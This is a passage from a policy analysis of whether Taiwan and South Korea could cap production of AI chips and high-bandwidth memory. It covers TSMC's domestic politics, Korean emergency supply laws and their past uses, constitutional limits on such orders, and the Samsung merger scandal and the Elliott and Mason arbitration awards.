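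The opposition still objected to TSMC's American factories. A KMT legislator called them a "substantial hollowing out of our country", a former TPP chairman spoke of selling Taiwan out, and the two parties proposed a bill to limit transfers of chip technology. Michael Turton, a Taipei Times columnist hostile to both parties, thought the alarm was baseless. He cited reports that TSMC would start or build ten factories in Taiwan in 2026, and an economist's estimate that less than 15 per cent of its advanced production would be in the United States by 2029.

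Whichever party governs, its rivals can thus accuse it of giving TSMC away, and they could say the same about a cap on output. A treaty led by Washington and Beijing would also divide each party. The DPP would find it hard to refuse the United States but would distrust a limit that China had helped to set. The KMT might welcome an agreement that included Beijing, but it has spent two years condemning American demands on TSMC. The government would need opposition votes to pass a law, unless the DPP won a majority in the legislative elections due in early 2028.

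### The dispute over who gains from chips

Before the November 2026 local elections, debate turned to who was benefiting from the boom. Economists expected Taiwan's economy to grow by more than 10 per cent that year, but 69.95 per cent of wage earners earned less than the average wage in the first quarter, the highest share since records began. Regular monthly pay averaged NT$57,710 in electronic components and NT$34,524 in hotels and restaurants. A Taipei resident told reporters that he might have felt the boom if he had bought chip shares earlier, but that only people who already had money could do so (The Korea Times' *Outside TSMC, ordinary Taiwanese remain detached from its bonuses, Taiwan's 10% growth* (2026)).

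By August, legislators were debating ways to share the wealth, as Chuang (2026) reported in *Lawmakers debate wealth-sharing policies as AI-related gains push Taiwan toward K-shaped economy*. In a K-shaped economy, some incomes rise while others stagnate or fall. The government had already paid every resident the equivalent of about US$310 between November 2025 and April 2026.

Housing costs and the distribution of wealth were the main campaign issues, according to Hindustan Times' *Taiwan's ruling party secures decade-best result in local polls, opposition retains Taipei* (2026). Voters who felt left out of the boom did not, on the whole, punish the ruling DPP, which doubled its tally to 10 of the 22 cities and counties, one of them subject to a recount. The KMT won 11, but in the mayoral and county races the DPP took 48 per cent of the vote, against 47 per cent for the KMT and TPP combined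 (VOA's *Taiwan’s local elections set stage for 2028 presidential race*, 2026).

The complaint in 2026 was that too little of the money from chips reached ordinary households. A cap could leave less to share, so even people who gain little from chips might object to it. A cap would be more popular if chip prices rose enough for the government to tax the extra profit and pay out the proceeds.

### What the state and small investors would lose

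The Taiwanese state helped found TSMC in 1987 with US$100 million and took about 49 per cent of the company. The Dutch firm Philips and several wealthy Taiwanese families supplied most of the remaining capital. The government later sold most of its shares because it believed state-owned companies eventually fail. Its National Development Fund now holds 6.38 per cent.

At the latest dividend rate, the fund receives nearly NT$60 billion (about US$1.8 billion) a year from TSMC. It could do little from inside the company to bring about a cap on output. Its board representative, like any other director, owes TSMC a duty of loyalty and could hardly argue for cutting profitable production without an order from the state.

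Tax matters more than the dividend. TSMC made a net profit of NT$1.72 trillion in 2025. At an effective tax rate of about 16 per cent, its income tax for the year would come to somewhat over NT$300 billion, roughly a tenth of what Taiwan's central government spends. Rising profits and share prices have also lifted tax revenue more generally, according to *絶好調の経済は台湾統一地方選挙にどう影響するのか* (2026), an article in the Japanese business magazine Toyo Keizai. A freeze at current output would preserve most of this revenue, but a deep cut would force the government to find other revenue while it might also have to compensate TSMC.

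More than a million people in Taiwan own TSMC shares directly, and many others own them through index funds. Some shareholders are attached to the company as well as to the money. In 2024 a 28-year-old teacher told the Taipei Times that he would keep the shares he had bought for about NT$500 each, and called TSMC the nation's pride and its holy mountain. According to Revolutionary Communist International, TSMC made up about 44 per cent of Taiwan's main share index in October 2026. At that weight, a 20 per cent fall in TSMC's share price would lower the index by almost 9 per cent if no other share moved.

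Future pensioners would lose too. The state's labour pension funds invest partly in Taiwanese shares, which is difficult to do without buying a lot of TSMC. By law, the treasury must make up the difference if a worker's pension account has earned less than a two-year bank deposit would have, so a long slump in TSMC's shares could cost taxpayers as well as savers.

### TSMC's workers

TSMC had 91,487 employees at the end of 2025. No union is publicly known to bargain over pay at its Taiwanese factories, although Taiwanese law lets any 30 employees of a company form one. Profit-sharing may be part of the reason workers have not organized, since it makes most of them well off by local standards. One employee told The Korea Times that pay was very high and most of his colleagues were satisfied.

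TSMC's bonus and profit-sharing pool for 2025 was NT$206.14 billion, up 46.6 per cent from NT$140.59 billion in 2024. Divided equally among all employees, that would be about NT$2.25 million each, or US$70,000. The pool equalled 12 per cent of net profit in both years, so bonuses depend on profit rather than on the number of wafers processed. If a cap on output raised prices enough to protect profits, bonuses would not fall. If profits fell by a quarter and the 12 per cent share stayed the same, the average employee would lose more than NT$560,000 a year.

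Without a union, TSMC's employees would have no obvious organisation to lead a protest. They could start one, but Taiwanese unions may strike only over the terms of employment, so a strike against the government's cap would be unlawful. Even a lawful strike must wait until mediation has failed and more than half of all the union's members have voted for it in a secret ballot. Employees could still demand that TSMC make up for lost bonuses, and workers at Micron's Taiwanese factories have recently disputed their share of the profits (CommonWealth Magazine's *Micron’s Pay Packages Show Just How Wide Taiwan’s AI Wage Gap* (2026)).

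Engineers would more likely respond by leaving, especially if some countries stayed outside the agreement. Technicians who lost their jobs might find others quite easily, since Taiwan's chip industry had 34,000 unfilled positions in mid-2025. But a cap would also reduce hiring at other makers of advanced chips, and few of the remaining jobs would pay as well.

### Residents who stopped a factory

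TSMC does not always get what it wants in Taiwan. In 2023 the Hsinchu Science Park planned to take 159 hectares of land, much of it rural, in the nearby district of Longtan. TSMC intended to build a factory there for chips of 2 nanometres and below. Officials promised residents fair compensation and told them that the site would produce chips worth at least NT$600 billion a year and create 5,900 jobs.

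Many residents did not want to sell at any price, because the land held their homes, ancestral temples and family graves. Chen Ting-yen, a restaurant and delivery worker, said officials were drawing a big pie, "but that pie was not for us". Residents protested at the hearing and later outside the presidential office. In October TSMC gave up the site and said it respected the local community (Taipei Times).

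The residents won even though the government considered TSMC's expansion in Taiwan strategically important to the economy and national security, as the economy minister told reporters after the company withdrew. Public support for the "sacred mountain" evidently has limits when people have to give up their homes for it. The protest moved the factory but did not reduce the number of chips TSMC planned to make. The company said it expected no effect on its growth, the economy ministry offered 426 hectares in other science parks, and mayors elsewhere competed for the factory. Kaohsiung's mayor, Chen Chi-mai, said his city was ready for more chip production.

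Local opposition could slow TSMC as a whole only if the government stopped finding alternatives. Rising demand for electricity may be a reason to stop. The chairman of Taiwan's state power company expects chips and AI to increase demand by more than 5 gigawatts between 2026 and 2030, and new power stations are often unpopular too. A government that wanted slower growth could let local objections and power shortages slow TSMC, but it could not control output precisely enough this way to meet a quota.

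### Could a government defend a cap as protecting the mountain?

There is a strong case that a cap is politically impossible. The parties already compete to look like TSMC's best protector, and a cap would reduce state revenue, investors' wealth and employees' bonuses. Both the government and the opposition have resisted American demands that would have moved some chip production without reducing the total. Persuading them to accept a cut should be harder, unless an AI disaster had changed public opinion or the United States had made its protection depend on Taiwan's agreement.

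But that case is weaker against a freeze than against a deep cut. In the polls and the party disputes, the main fear was that the best technology would leave Taiwan, which a treaty could be written to prevent. If the treaty froze each country's share of advanced production, barred new leading-edge factories everywhere and stopped China from expanding its own, TSMC would keep its lead without having to keep building factories in Arizona. The KMT and TPP would get much of what they wanted from their bill on technology transfers, and the DPP could present the treaty as a guarantee of the silicon shield.

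A president could plausibly win an election with that argument, as long as TSMC's profits held up. The argument would be much harder to make for halving output, because voters would notice the lost income long before they could tell whether the island was safer.

The other governments would also have to accept those terms. China has spent years trying to end its dependence on foreign chips and would be reluctant to make it permanent. The Trump administration wants American factories to meet 40 per cent of the country's demand for advanced chips by the end of the president's term, according to the Stimson Center's *All-In on AI*. If Washington insisted on that target under a fixed worldwide cap, every additional chip made in Arizona would mean one fewer made in Taiwan, and Taiwanese leaders would lose their best argument for the cap.

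## South Korea's emergency supply orders, from masks to petrochemicals

South Korean law, unlike Taiwan's, gives the government a standing power over companies' production plans. This power has been in the Price Stabilization Act since 1976, and a 2022 act created a similar power over chips. Samsung Electronics and SK hynix make around four-fifths of the world's high-bandwidth memory, so an order to both would soon affect the supply of AI chips. But Korean governments have used the 1976 power only during shortages, to get products to the people who needed them.

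### Orders under the Price Stabilization Act

Article 6 of the act lets the government issue an emergency supply adjustment, a temporary order governing the production, sale or shipment of a good. (Emergency labour adjustment, which suspends a strike, is a separate power.) The government may issue a supply order when prices are rising sharply and a shortage threatens people's livelihoods and the wider economy. Under the order, it can instruct producers, traders, carriers and warehouses on production plans, shipments, imports and exports, storage and distribution. An order can last up to five months.

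Anyone who breaks an order faces up to three years in prison or a fine of up to 100 million won (roughly US$70,000), according to Financial News' *A War on Hoarding and Stockpiling* (2026). The fine would be negligible for Samsung, but the risk of prison would presumably worry its managers.

Under the act, an instruction about production plans does not have to raise output. A minister could tell a factory to make less of one product so that it could make more of a scarcer one. But cutting output for any other reason would worsen the shortage that allowed the minister to act.

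#### Masks in 2020

The government first used the power in February 2020, when COVID-19 caused a shortage of masks. Manufacturers had to report their daily output and shipments. From late February they also had to sell at least half of what they made to public outlets such as post offices and pharmacies, and could export no more than a tenth. In March the government raised the public share to 80 per cent and stopped nearly all exports. When the order reached its five-month limit in July, the government replaced it with a looser one, so the limit did not prevent a second order on the same product.

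Most manufacturers complied. They had good reason to, because the state was buying nearly everything they could make. Daily output rose from about 6.6 million masks at the end of January to more than ten million in March. But one maker of dental masks announced that it would stop production, complaining that the state procurement agency had offered a price that covered about half its costs.

Prosecutors pursued people who evaded the rules. One employee of a mask manufacturer received a fine for manipulating trading volumes and reselling masks at inflated prices, according to *Busan Attorney Defense Case* by Daeryun, the law firm that handled the defense.

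The Supreme Court decided a harder case in *2023도2836 물가안정에관한법률위반* (2024). A company had a contract to sell masks to public bodies until 2022, but because of the emergency order the procurement agency suspended the sales and then ended the contract. Prosecutors charged the company with breaching the order and with hoarding. The court held that hoarding requires an intention to profiteer, which prosecutors must strictly prove. It doubted that the company had this intention, since it had paid about 1,950 won a mask and sold some for as little as 1,200. The state's decision to end the contract might also explain why masks were left unsold. The court rejected the appeal on the charge of breaching the order as inadmissible, but it sent the whole case back because the lower court had imposed one sentence for both offences.

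A chipmaker that exceeded a cap would face the first kind of charge, which does not require proof of profiteering. Prosecutors would need only the order and an accurate count of what the factory made.

#### Urea solution in 2021

Diesel vehicles need urea solution to clean their exhaust. South Korea bought 97 per cent of its imported urea from China, which restricted exports in October 2021. In November the government limited truck drivers to 30 litres per purchase and sent more than 100 officials to inspect urea solution factories every day, as Joo recounted in *Emergency Supply Adjustment Measures Not Seen in 44 Years*. Importers and producers had to report their stocks and sales.

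Producers had little to gain from resisting, because they were short of urea themselves. The crisis eased mainly because the government found 30,000 tonnes of urea in ten other countries and China released shipments that Korean buyers had already ordered. The reporter Joo blamed the government for acting too late, and Prime Minister Kim Boo-kyum admitted to parliament that earlier action might have helped.

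### Petrochemicals in 2026

The third use followed the war in the Middle East, which disrupted shipments of oil and of naphtha, an oil product that Korean plants turn into raw materials for plastics. From 13 March the government required refiners to ship at least 90 per cent as much fuel as they had a year earlier, Financial News (2026) reported. Two weeks later the government restricted naphtha exports and banned hoarding, according to *정부, 에틸렌 등 석유화학 원료 매점매석 금지 조치* in the newspaper Kyunghyang Shinmun.

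On 15 April the government extended the rules to seven feedstocks made from naphtha, including ethylene and propylene. It capped each company's stocks relative to the same period a year earlier. If shortages continued, it would directly control production, shipments and sales, giving priority to hospitals, makers of daily necessities, the military and key industries such as chipmaking. Companies that lost money because of such an order could recover some or all of it, according to Asia Economy's *Prohibition of Hoarding Ethylene and Propylene... Expanded Oversight of Petrochemical Feedstocks*.

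The government had been enforcing both the hoarding ban and emergency supply adjustment for the seven feedstocks since 15 April, Financial News reported on 17 April in *Koo Yun-cheol* (2026). But the industry minister, Kim Jung-kwan, had said only that the government would use production orders if necessary, Segye Ilbo reported in *비중동 원유 도입 땐 운임 차액 전액 지원*. Companies' immediate duty was to keep their feedstock inventories down, and no production order for the feedstocks is publicly known.

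Subsidies probably did as much as the rules to keep the plants running. For contracts signed between April and June, the government set aside 674.4 billion won to cover half of the rise in naphtha prices since the war began. By late July the industry had secured at least as much naphtha through August as a year earlier, even though Iran had again declared the Strait of Hormuz closed (*정부, 나프타 수급 긴급 점검*, in the technology newspaper ETNews).

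The finance ministry was less satisfied with its legal powers. It could order a hoarding company to correct the breach but could not force it to sell, so the system depended on voluntary cooperation (Financial News, *Government Takes Aim at Hoarding and Price Gouging*, 2026). In May the ministry proposed new powers to order companies to dispose of goods by a deadline and to fine them repeatedly if they refused. These orders would also apply to breaches of an emergency supply adjustment, according to Asia Economy's *Penalty Surcharges to Exceed Illicit Gains for Hoarding*. The ministry also proposed fining hoarders more than their illegal profit. Fines set this way would be more useful for enforcing a cap on output, because a memory maker could otherwise earn back the maximum fine by selling a few hundred extra stacks.

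#### Cutting capacity without an order

In the same years, the government was also trying to shrink the petrochemical industry. Chinese competitors had built so many plants that Korean companies were losing money on ethylene. In August 2025, ten companies signed a voluntary agreement to cut 2.7 to 3.7 million tonnes of annual capacity. The government offered help to companies that made cuts and threatened to withhold it from the rest.

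By September 2026 companies in Daesan and Yeosu were planning to remove about 2.5 million tonnes of capacity, but in Ulsan S-Oil, which Saudi Aramco controls, was about to open a new 1.8-million-tonne plant. The government had no rule for dividing the burden between companies that closed old plants and one that had invested in a new one (이 (2026), *대산·여수 250만톤 감축, 울산 180만톤 증설···정부 조정력 시험대*). The net reduction would be only about 0.7 million tonnes. Even that may overstate the fall in supply, because some of the plants due to close had already stopped (김 (2026), *249만톤 감산의 착시···석화업계 공급과잉 해소 효과 따져보니*). In late November the three Ulsan companies still had no final plan, though the government was pressing them to agree on one by the end of the year (Newsway, *석화 구조조정 골든타임* (2026)).

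The planned petrochemical cuts are a closer precedent for a chip cap than any of the emergency orders, but not an encouraging one. The petrochemical companies had a commercial reason to cut, since producing less ethylene would raise prices, but more than a year later they were still arguing over who should do it. Samsung and SK hynix have no such reason, because they are earning record profits from memory. They would also want to know whether a company with a new factory had to cut as much as one with old factories.

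### The laws written for chips

South Korea's 2022 act on national high-tech strategic industries (the high-tech industries act) contains a power modelled on the one from 1976. The power covers products based on technologies that the industry minister has designated as strategic. These include advanced DRAM, the memory chips that manufacturers stack to make high-bandwidth memory.

Under Article 10 the government may adjust the "establishment, implementation, and amendment of production plans" for up to six months. It may also adjust supply plans, "including preferential domestic supply", and arrangements for storage and transport. The cabinet and a committee chaired by the prime minister must first consider the measure. The government must cancel it without delay once the reason for it no longer applies.

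The government can use Article 10 when something like a natural disaster or "sudden changes in international trade conditions" threatens "the stable supply of and demand for" the products in a way that could seriously hinder the national economy. A glut also upsets the balance of supply and demand, so the article might support a cut in output if memory prices collapsed. A government lawyer could even argue that a new treaty limiting AI chips was itself a sudden change in trade conditions.

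I doubt the second argument would succeed. The government would have to show that the economy would suffer unless it intervened, and a cap would cause such harm, not prevent it. The act is also meant to help strategic industries grow. Article 10 is weak in practice too, because the penalty provisions list no punishment for disobeying an adjustment. Someone who misuses data that companies supplied for an adjustment can go to prison for a year, and someone who steals a strategic technology for use abroad faces at least five years. Judging by the table of contents from the Ministry of Trade, Industry and Resources (2024), the act as amended in December 2024 also has no article on compensation for an adjustment.

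The framework act on supply chains, in force since June 2024, is an even weaker basis for a cap. It provides for "emergency supply–demand adjustment measures" for goods the government has designated as crisis items, and for compensation for losses, according to the summary in the IEA's *Framework Act on Supply Chain Stabilisation Support for Economic Security*. The act defines economic security as a state in which essential goods flow smoothly into the country and do not improperly leave it. A ministry could use that definition to keep memory chips in the country, but could hardly use it to order companies to make fewer.

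| Power | What the government may direct | When | For how long | Compensation and penalty |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Price Stabilization Act, Article 6 | Production plans, shipments, trade, storage | Sharp price rises and a shortage | Up to five months | Some or all losses under the 2026 rule; up to three years in prison or 100 million won |
| High-tech industries act, Article 10 | Production and supply plans, storage, transport | Unstable supply and demand that threatens the economy | Up to six months | No provision for either |
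| Supply chain framework act, Article 30 | Supply of and demand for crisis items | A supply chain emergency | Temporary | Compensation for losses |
| Constitution, Article 76 | Any economic matter, with the force of law | A grave crisis with no time to convene parliament | No fixed limit, but parliament must approve | Depends on the order |

A separate act on materials, parts and equipment has included a similar emergency power since 2023. The Semiconductor Special Act of 2026, which mainly supports the industry, does not fill the gap.

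### Exports of chips and technology

In this industry, a limit on exports would work almost like a cap on output. Korean companies send most of their high-bandwidth memory to Taiwan, where TSMC joins it to logic chips, so the limit would apply to most of the stacks they make.

Companies need a licence under the Foreign Trade Act to export strategic goods, which the government lists mainly according to four international control regimes. The act has a second kind of licence for unlisted goods that could help someone make weapons of mass destruction. Since August 2024 the government has also been able to list goods based on looser cooperation, for example when many members of a regime support a control that the regime has not formally adopted. Kim Wan-gi, a researcher at Seoul National University, explains this change in *경제안보 관련 법률들의 헌법적 근거와 한계* (2026). The change would help if most chip-producing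 countries agreed to restrict AI memory but one member blocked a formal decision.

Article 11 of the same act looks more useful. It lets the industry minister restrict or ban exports of goods to carry out treaty obligations. If South Korea had ratified an agreement that limited AI memory, the minister could designate high-bandwidth memory and set a yearly export ceiling without having to show that any customer was dangerous. South Korea can also sign treaties in the ordinary way, so unlike Taiwan, it would not face the problem of enforcing an agreement it could not join.

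Kim Wan-gi thinks the constitution limits such controls. In his view, a long ban on nearly all exports of a product could violate the essence of the freedom to do business if it threatened the manufacturer's survival. A ceiling one-fifth below current exports would not endanger either of Korea's two large memory makers, so the constitutional limit should matter only for a much deeper cut.

The industrial technology protection act controls exports of "national core technology", meaning technology whose loss abroad could seriously harm national security or the economy. A company needs approval to export it if the state helped fund the research, and otherwise must notify the ministry beforehand. Under the stricter high-tech industries act, a company needs approval to export strategic technology regardless of who funded the research. The minister must consider the effects on security and the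 economy, and can order a company to stop or reverse an unapproved export.

These approvals could help prevent companies from moving production abroad, though they would not reduce what a factory in Icheon or Pyeongtaek makes. SK hynix is building a plant in Indiana to stack and package high-bandwidth memory. Under a cap, the ministry could refuse to let the company transfer its newest stacking methods there. The export ceiling would also have to count unstacked memory chips, or SK hynix could ship them to Indiana and stack and package them there.

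### What the constitution allows

Article 119 of the constitution bases the economy on the freedom and initiative of individuals and companies, but allows the state to regulate it for several purposes, including balanced growth and stability. Article 126 bars the state from nationalising private companies or controlling their management, except where a statute provides for it to meet "urgent necessities of national defense or the national economy".

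The Constitutional Court applied both articles in 1993, in a case about the Kukje Group, one of the country's largest conglomerates. In 1985 the finance minister, with the president's approval, decided to break up the group and had its main bank carry out the plan. The court held that the state had violated the freedom of enterprise because no statute allowed officials to do this. If a government used Samsung's banks to press the company to cut production, without a law allowing it, the government would risk losing in court for the same reason.

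Kim Wan-gi thinks Article 126 would probably rule out an intervention like the Dutch one in Nexperia, because the need would not be urgent enough. He also cites an older scholar, Han Tae-yeon, who argued that the exception applies to whole industries such as steel or power, not to a single company. A Korean cap should therefore cover every company that makes high-bandwidth memory in the country, even though there are currently only two.

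A cap on output might not count as control of management. In 1998 the Constitutional Court upheld a rule that taxi companies must collect all fares from their drivers instead of charging them a fixed daily sum. The court found no breach of Article 126, because the companies did not have to give up seeking profit or submit to broad state supervision. A memory maker under a cap would still choose its products, prices, customers and investments. I think the court would treat a moderate cap as ordinary regulation, but requiring a state official to approve each month's production plan would be much closer to control of management.

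Even then, Article 37 allows the state to restrict rights only by statute and only where necessary. The court examines whether the aim is legitimate, whether the measure serves it, whether a milder one would be enough, and whether the public benefit outweighs the private loss. As in the Netherlands and Taiwan, companies would probably argue that a milder measure was available.

#### When the state must pay

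Article 23 guarantees property rights but requires owners to use their property in keeping with the public welfare. If the state takes, uses or restricts property for a public need, a statute must provide just compensation. Kim Wan-gi believes this duty applies whenever the government relies on the exception in Article 126.

The state might still owe less than the companies expect. In February 2016, after a North Korean nuclear test and rocket launch, the government shut the Kaesong Industrial Complex, a site in North Korea where about 120 South Korean companies ran factories. The companies argued that they were entitled to compensation, but in 2022 the Constitutional Court unanimously rejected their complaint, holding that Article 23 does not protect lost business profits or a fall in share value as property. Samsung could reply that Kaesong was an obviously risky place to invest, whereas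 the government had encouraged it to build memory factories at home. But a cap would mostly cost Samsung future profits, and the court refused to make the state pay for that kind of loss.

#### Emergency orders by the president

Article 76 lets the president issue economic orders with the force of law in a grave crisis, if there is no time to convene the National Assembly. The orders may go no further than necessary. The president must report them to the assembly without delay, and they lapse if it refuses to approve them.

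President Kim Young-sam used this power on the evening of 12 August 1993. Many Koreans kept money in accounts under false or borrowed names, which helped them evade tax and pay bribes. His order required banks to deal with customers only under their real names and froze withdrawals from existing accounts until the holders had proved who they were. The order had to be prepared in secret, because an open debate would have given people time to move their money. The National Assembly approved it a week later, and it remained in force until a statute replaced it at the end of 1997.

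The order is evidence that a president can change economic life overnight and that the change can last for years. But the Constitutional Court, which upheld it in 1996, ruled that a president may issue such an order only when a crisis has actually occurred, not to prevent one or to promote the public welfare. The law journal article *긴급재정·경제명령권에 관한 소고* welcomes the court's willingness to review such orders but criticizes the review as careless and contradictory. A president could perhaps use Article 76 after an AI disaster had thrown the economy into chaos, but a cap on chip output intended to prevent such a disaster would fail the court's test. The cap also would not need to be imposed by surprise, because chipmakers cannot hide a year's production in the time a bill takes to pass.

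### An order to cut high-bandwidth memory by a fifth

If the government ordered both Korean companies to make 20 per cent less high-bandwidth memory than the year before, world supply would fall by about 16 per cent, assuming they supply four-fifths of the market. It would fall by less if Micron made more. The limit would have to be set in gigabytes instead of stacks, because manufacturers keep fitting more memory into each stack.

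The 1976 and 2022 acts both let the government direct production plans, so their text would allow an order to produce less. The order's purpose would be the problem, except during a shortage of ordinary memory. Micron estimates that high-bandwidth memory needs about three times as much wafer area per gigabyte as ordinary DRAM. If phone makers, carmakers and hospitals could not get enough ordinary memory, the government could tell Samsung and SK hynix to move some production lines back to it. This would relieve a real shortage while reducing the supply of high-bandwidth memory for AI. A court would probably uphold the order while the shortage lasted, but the government could not honestly keep it once ordinary memory was plentiful again.

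The time limits would greatly weaken a cut in output. A memory wafer spends about three months in the factory before workers stack and test the chips. If the order applied only to new wafers, a five-month cut would reduce deliveries for only five months, after a delay, and customers would draw on their stocks during that time. An order covering the stacking step would work faster, but the companies could store the unstacked chips and use them as soon as it lapsed. The government might issue a second order, as it did for masks, but it would have to justify each one with a current shortage.

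Compensation would depend on which act the government used. Under the 2026 petrochemical rule, the government promised to cover some or all losses, and the memory makers would expect similar treatment under the Price Stabilization Act. Under the high-tech industries act they might get nothing, so they would have more reason to sue. They could ask an administrative court to annul the order and to suspend it in the meantime. Korean judges suspend an order only if it would cause harm that is hard to repair, and they usually consider financial losses repairable unless they threaten the company's survival. The cut might therefore end before any court decided whether it was lawful.

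## Samsung's place in Korean politics

A South Korean government that wanted to limit memory output would have to deal with Samsung, the country's largest chaebol. A chaebol is a group of companies in many industries controlled by one family, usually the founder's. Samsung's companies make chips and phones, sell life insurance, build ships and run a theme park. Lee Jae-yong, the founder's grandson, heads the group. His rise led to a president's downfall, two prison terms for Lee and two successful claims by foreign investors against the state.

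### How the Lee family controls Samsung

Lee personally owns less than 2 per cent of Samsung Electronics, the group's chipmaker. Most of his power over it comes through other companies. He is the largest shareholder in Samsung C&T, a construction and trading company, with about a fifth of its shares. Samsung C&T owns about 5 per cent of Samsung Electronics and about a fifth of Samsung Life Insurance, which holds roughly another 8 per cent of the chipmaker.

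Together with his relatives' shares and some smaller holdings, this gives Lee influence over nearly 20 per cent of Samsung Electronics. The other shareholders rarely act together, so the family can usually choose who runs the company.

### The merger of Samsung C&T and Cheil Industries

Lee Jae-yong did not yet have this position in May 2014, when his father, Lee Kun-hee, had a heart attack. The children faced a huge inheritance tax bill. Lee Jae-yong owned no shares in Samsung C&T, which then held about 4 per cent of Samsung Electronics, but he owned about 23 per cent of Cheil Industries, the affiliate with the theme park. If Cheil absorbed Samsung C&T, he would become the largest shareholder in the merged company without buying any shares.

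Samsung C&T and Cheil announced the merger, worth about $8 billion, in May 2015. Samsung C&T shareholders would get 0.35 Cheil shares for each share they held. The fewer new shares Cheil issued, the larger Lee's stake in the merged company would be. He ended up with about 16.5 per cent, but would have had a little over 13 per cent at the ratio of 0.64 that analysts at the National Pension Service first thought appropriate.

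*Republic of Korea v Elliott Associates, LP* (Foxton, 2026), an English ruling on one of the investors' claims, describes what happened next. The judge accepted that the family wanted the merger partly for the succession, though it may have had business reasons too. Elliott, an American hedge fund with 7.12 per cent of Samsung C&T, thought the terms badly undervalued the company and campaigned against them.

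The merger needed two-thirds of the votes at Samsung C&T's shareholder meeting. The National Pension Service, which invests the public's retirement savings, held 11.94 per cent and could decide the outcome. Its guidelines required it to oppose any merger likely to reduce the value of its shares, and to refer difficult cases to a committee of outside experts. Those experts had just rejected a similar merger at SK, the chaebol that owns SK hynix.

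On 29 June 2015 President Park Geun-hye told her secretaries to "take good care of the NPS voting rights". Foxton found that she meant them to get the merger through. She later told investigators that it had worried her to see a foreign hedge fund attack a leading Korean company. The day after her order, officials from the health ministry, which supervises the pension fund, told the fund's managers to keep the decision away from the experts and asked them not to mention the minister.

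The fund's analysts then had to make the terms look acceptable. They had lowered their estimate of a fair ratio to 0.46, but that was still well above 0.35. To make up the difference, they needed about 2 trillion won of "synergies", the extra value a merger is supposed to create. According to the fund's own audit in 2018, they raised the assumed sales growth in steps of 5 per cent until they reached that figure, and the calculation took four hours.

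The pension fund's investment committee, made up of its own managers and staff, voted for the merger by eight to four on 10 July. A week later, shareholders approved it with 69.53 per cent of the votes cast at their meeting. Without the fund's votes, the merger would have failed.

### The trials of Park and Lee

In 2016 Korean journalists discovered that Park's friend Choi Soon-sil, who held no office, had been influencing the government and collecting money from large companies. Samsung had paid for horses and riding training for Choi's daughter, among other things. Millions of people joined protests against Park. The National Assembly impeached her that December, and the Constitutional Court removed her from office on 10 March 2017. Criminal courts found that Lee had improperly sought Park's help with his succession and that she had accepted bribes from Samsung. She was serving a 20-year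 sentence for corruption when her successor, Moon Jae-in, pardoned her in December 2021.

Lee's own case went back and forth for more than three years.

| Date | What happened to Lee |
|---|---|
| August 2017 | A Seoul court sentences him to five years in prison for bribery |
| February 2018 | An appeal court halves the sentence and suspends it, and he leaves prison after about a year |
| August 2019 | The Supreme Court orders a new appeal hearing, because the appeal court wrongly left the succession out of the bribery case |
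| January 2021 | The appeal court sends him back to prison with a sentence of two and a half years |
| August 2021 | He leaves on parole |
| August 2022 | President Yoon Suk-yeol pardons him |

When Lee was pardoned, his sentence had already ended, but he was still under a five-year restriction on working for the company. The government said it was pardoning business leaders to help the country through an economic crisis. Two months later, Lee became executive chairman of Samsung Electronics.

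Prosecutors had charged Lee in a separate case with manipulating share prices and falsifying accounts to push the merger through. A Seoul court acquitted him in February 2024, an appeal court agreed a year later, and the Supreme Court confirmed the acquittal on 17 July 2025. The acquittal did not overturn the bribery conviction. The appeal court accepted that one aim of the merger was to secure the succession, but it also saw business reasons for the deal. It thought there was a strong possibility that Samsung had defended itself lawfully in a fight over control, and that this was enough to create reasonable doubt.

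The officials who had arranged the pension fund's vote were punished more severely. The health minister, Moon Hyung-pyo, and the fund's investment chief, Hong Wan-sun, each received two and a half years in prison.

### How Elliott and Mason won their claims

Elliott and Mason, another American fund that had owned Samsung C&T shares, brought arbitration claims against South Korea in 2018 under its free trade agreement with the United States. The agreement promises American investors the minimum treatment that customary international law requires. To win, the funds had to show that the South Korean state had treated them seriously improperly and that this had cost them money.

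South Korea's main defence was that the vote had been cast by the pension fund, which was not part of the state. The tribunal in Elliott's case rejected this in June 2023. It held that the fund's finances and functions depended so closely on the government that the fund was effectively part of the state. It also found that the officials' conduct was unjust and amounted to wilful neglect of duty.

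Mason's tribunal reached a similar result in April 2024 on different grounds. Most of its members thought that the pension fund was not part of the state, but the president and the health ministry obviously were. The tribunal reasoned that without their interference, the outside experts would have received the case and voted against the merger.

The tribunal in Elliott's case compared what Elliott received for its shares with what they would have been worth without the merger, and awarded about 6 per cent of the claim.

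| | Elliott | Mason |
|---|---|---|
| Claim | $770 million | About $200 million |
| Damages | $48.5 million | About $32 million |
| Total with interest and costs | About $113 million | About $60.5 million |
| Court challenge | Partly successful in London, but the tribunal then restored the award | Failed in Singapore |
| State of the case in December 2026 | South Korea accepted the award on 28 October 2026 | South Korea gave up its challenge in April 2025 |

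KED Global reported that South Korea had agreed to pay Mason about 86 billion won after a Singapore court refused to annul the award. South Korea fought Elliott for longer. The High Court in London dismissed its challenge in 2024, but the Court of Appeal revived it on 17 July 2025, the same day the Supreme Court in Seoul cleared Lee (Reuters' *South Korea wins UK appeal over arbitration ruling in Samsung merger case* (2025)).

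In February 2026 Foxton ruled that the pension fund was not a state organ. He let the findings against the president's office and the ministry stand, but sent the case back because the tribunal had not clearly decided whether their conduct alone had caused Elliott's loss. He did this "with reluctance", since he thought Elliott might well be entitled to the same money anyway. South Korea's Ministry of Justice announced in *Korea Prevails in Section 67 Challenge at the English Court* (2026) that it had lifted the obligation to pay 160 billion won in compensation.

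That relief lasted seven months. South Korea had argued before the tribunal that the pension fund would have approved the merger without any interference (서, 2026, *정부, 美엘리엇에 투자분쟁 일부 패소*). The same three arbitrators rejected that argument on 30 September. Elliott Investment Management, the winning side, reported in *Arbitral tribunal orders South Korea to pay 113 million dollars* (2026) that the tribunal found the fund would have voted against the merger if left alone. Four weeks later the government dropped the case after weighing its chances against the cost of more litigation (Korea JoongAng Daily, *Korea drops eight-year Elliott dispute over Samsung merger*).

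Korean investors who had lost money in the same merger got nothing, because Korean courts doubted that Hong had changed the committee's vote. In November 2026 Son Sol, a member of parliament from the small Progressive Party, asked why the public should pay the bill for Park and Lee. The vice-minister of justice promised to examine whether the state could recover the money from those responsible, according to the news agency Newspim. He said the state would have to show intent or gross negligence.

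### What the awards mean for an output cap

A government that lacked the votes for a law might try to limit chip production through the pension fund, which has held 7 to 8 per cent of Samsung Electronics in recent years. Shareholders do not vote on how many chips a factory makes, but the fund could press the board in private or vote against directors who refused to cooperate. Under the guidelines in force in 2015, the fund was supposed to oppose proposals that lower shareholder value, as a production cut normally would. Officials would probably have to push the fund to ignore such rules, as Park's officials did.

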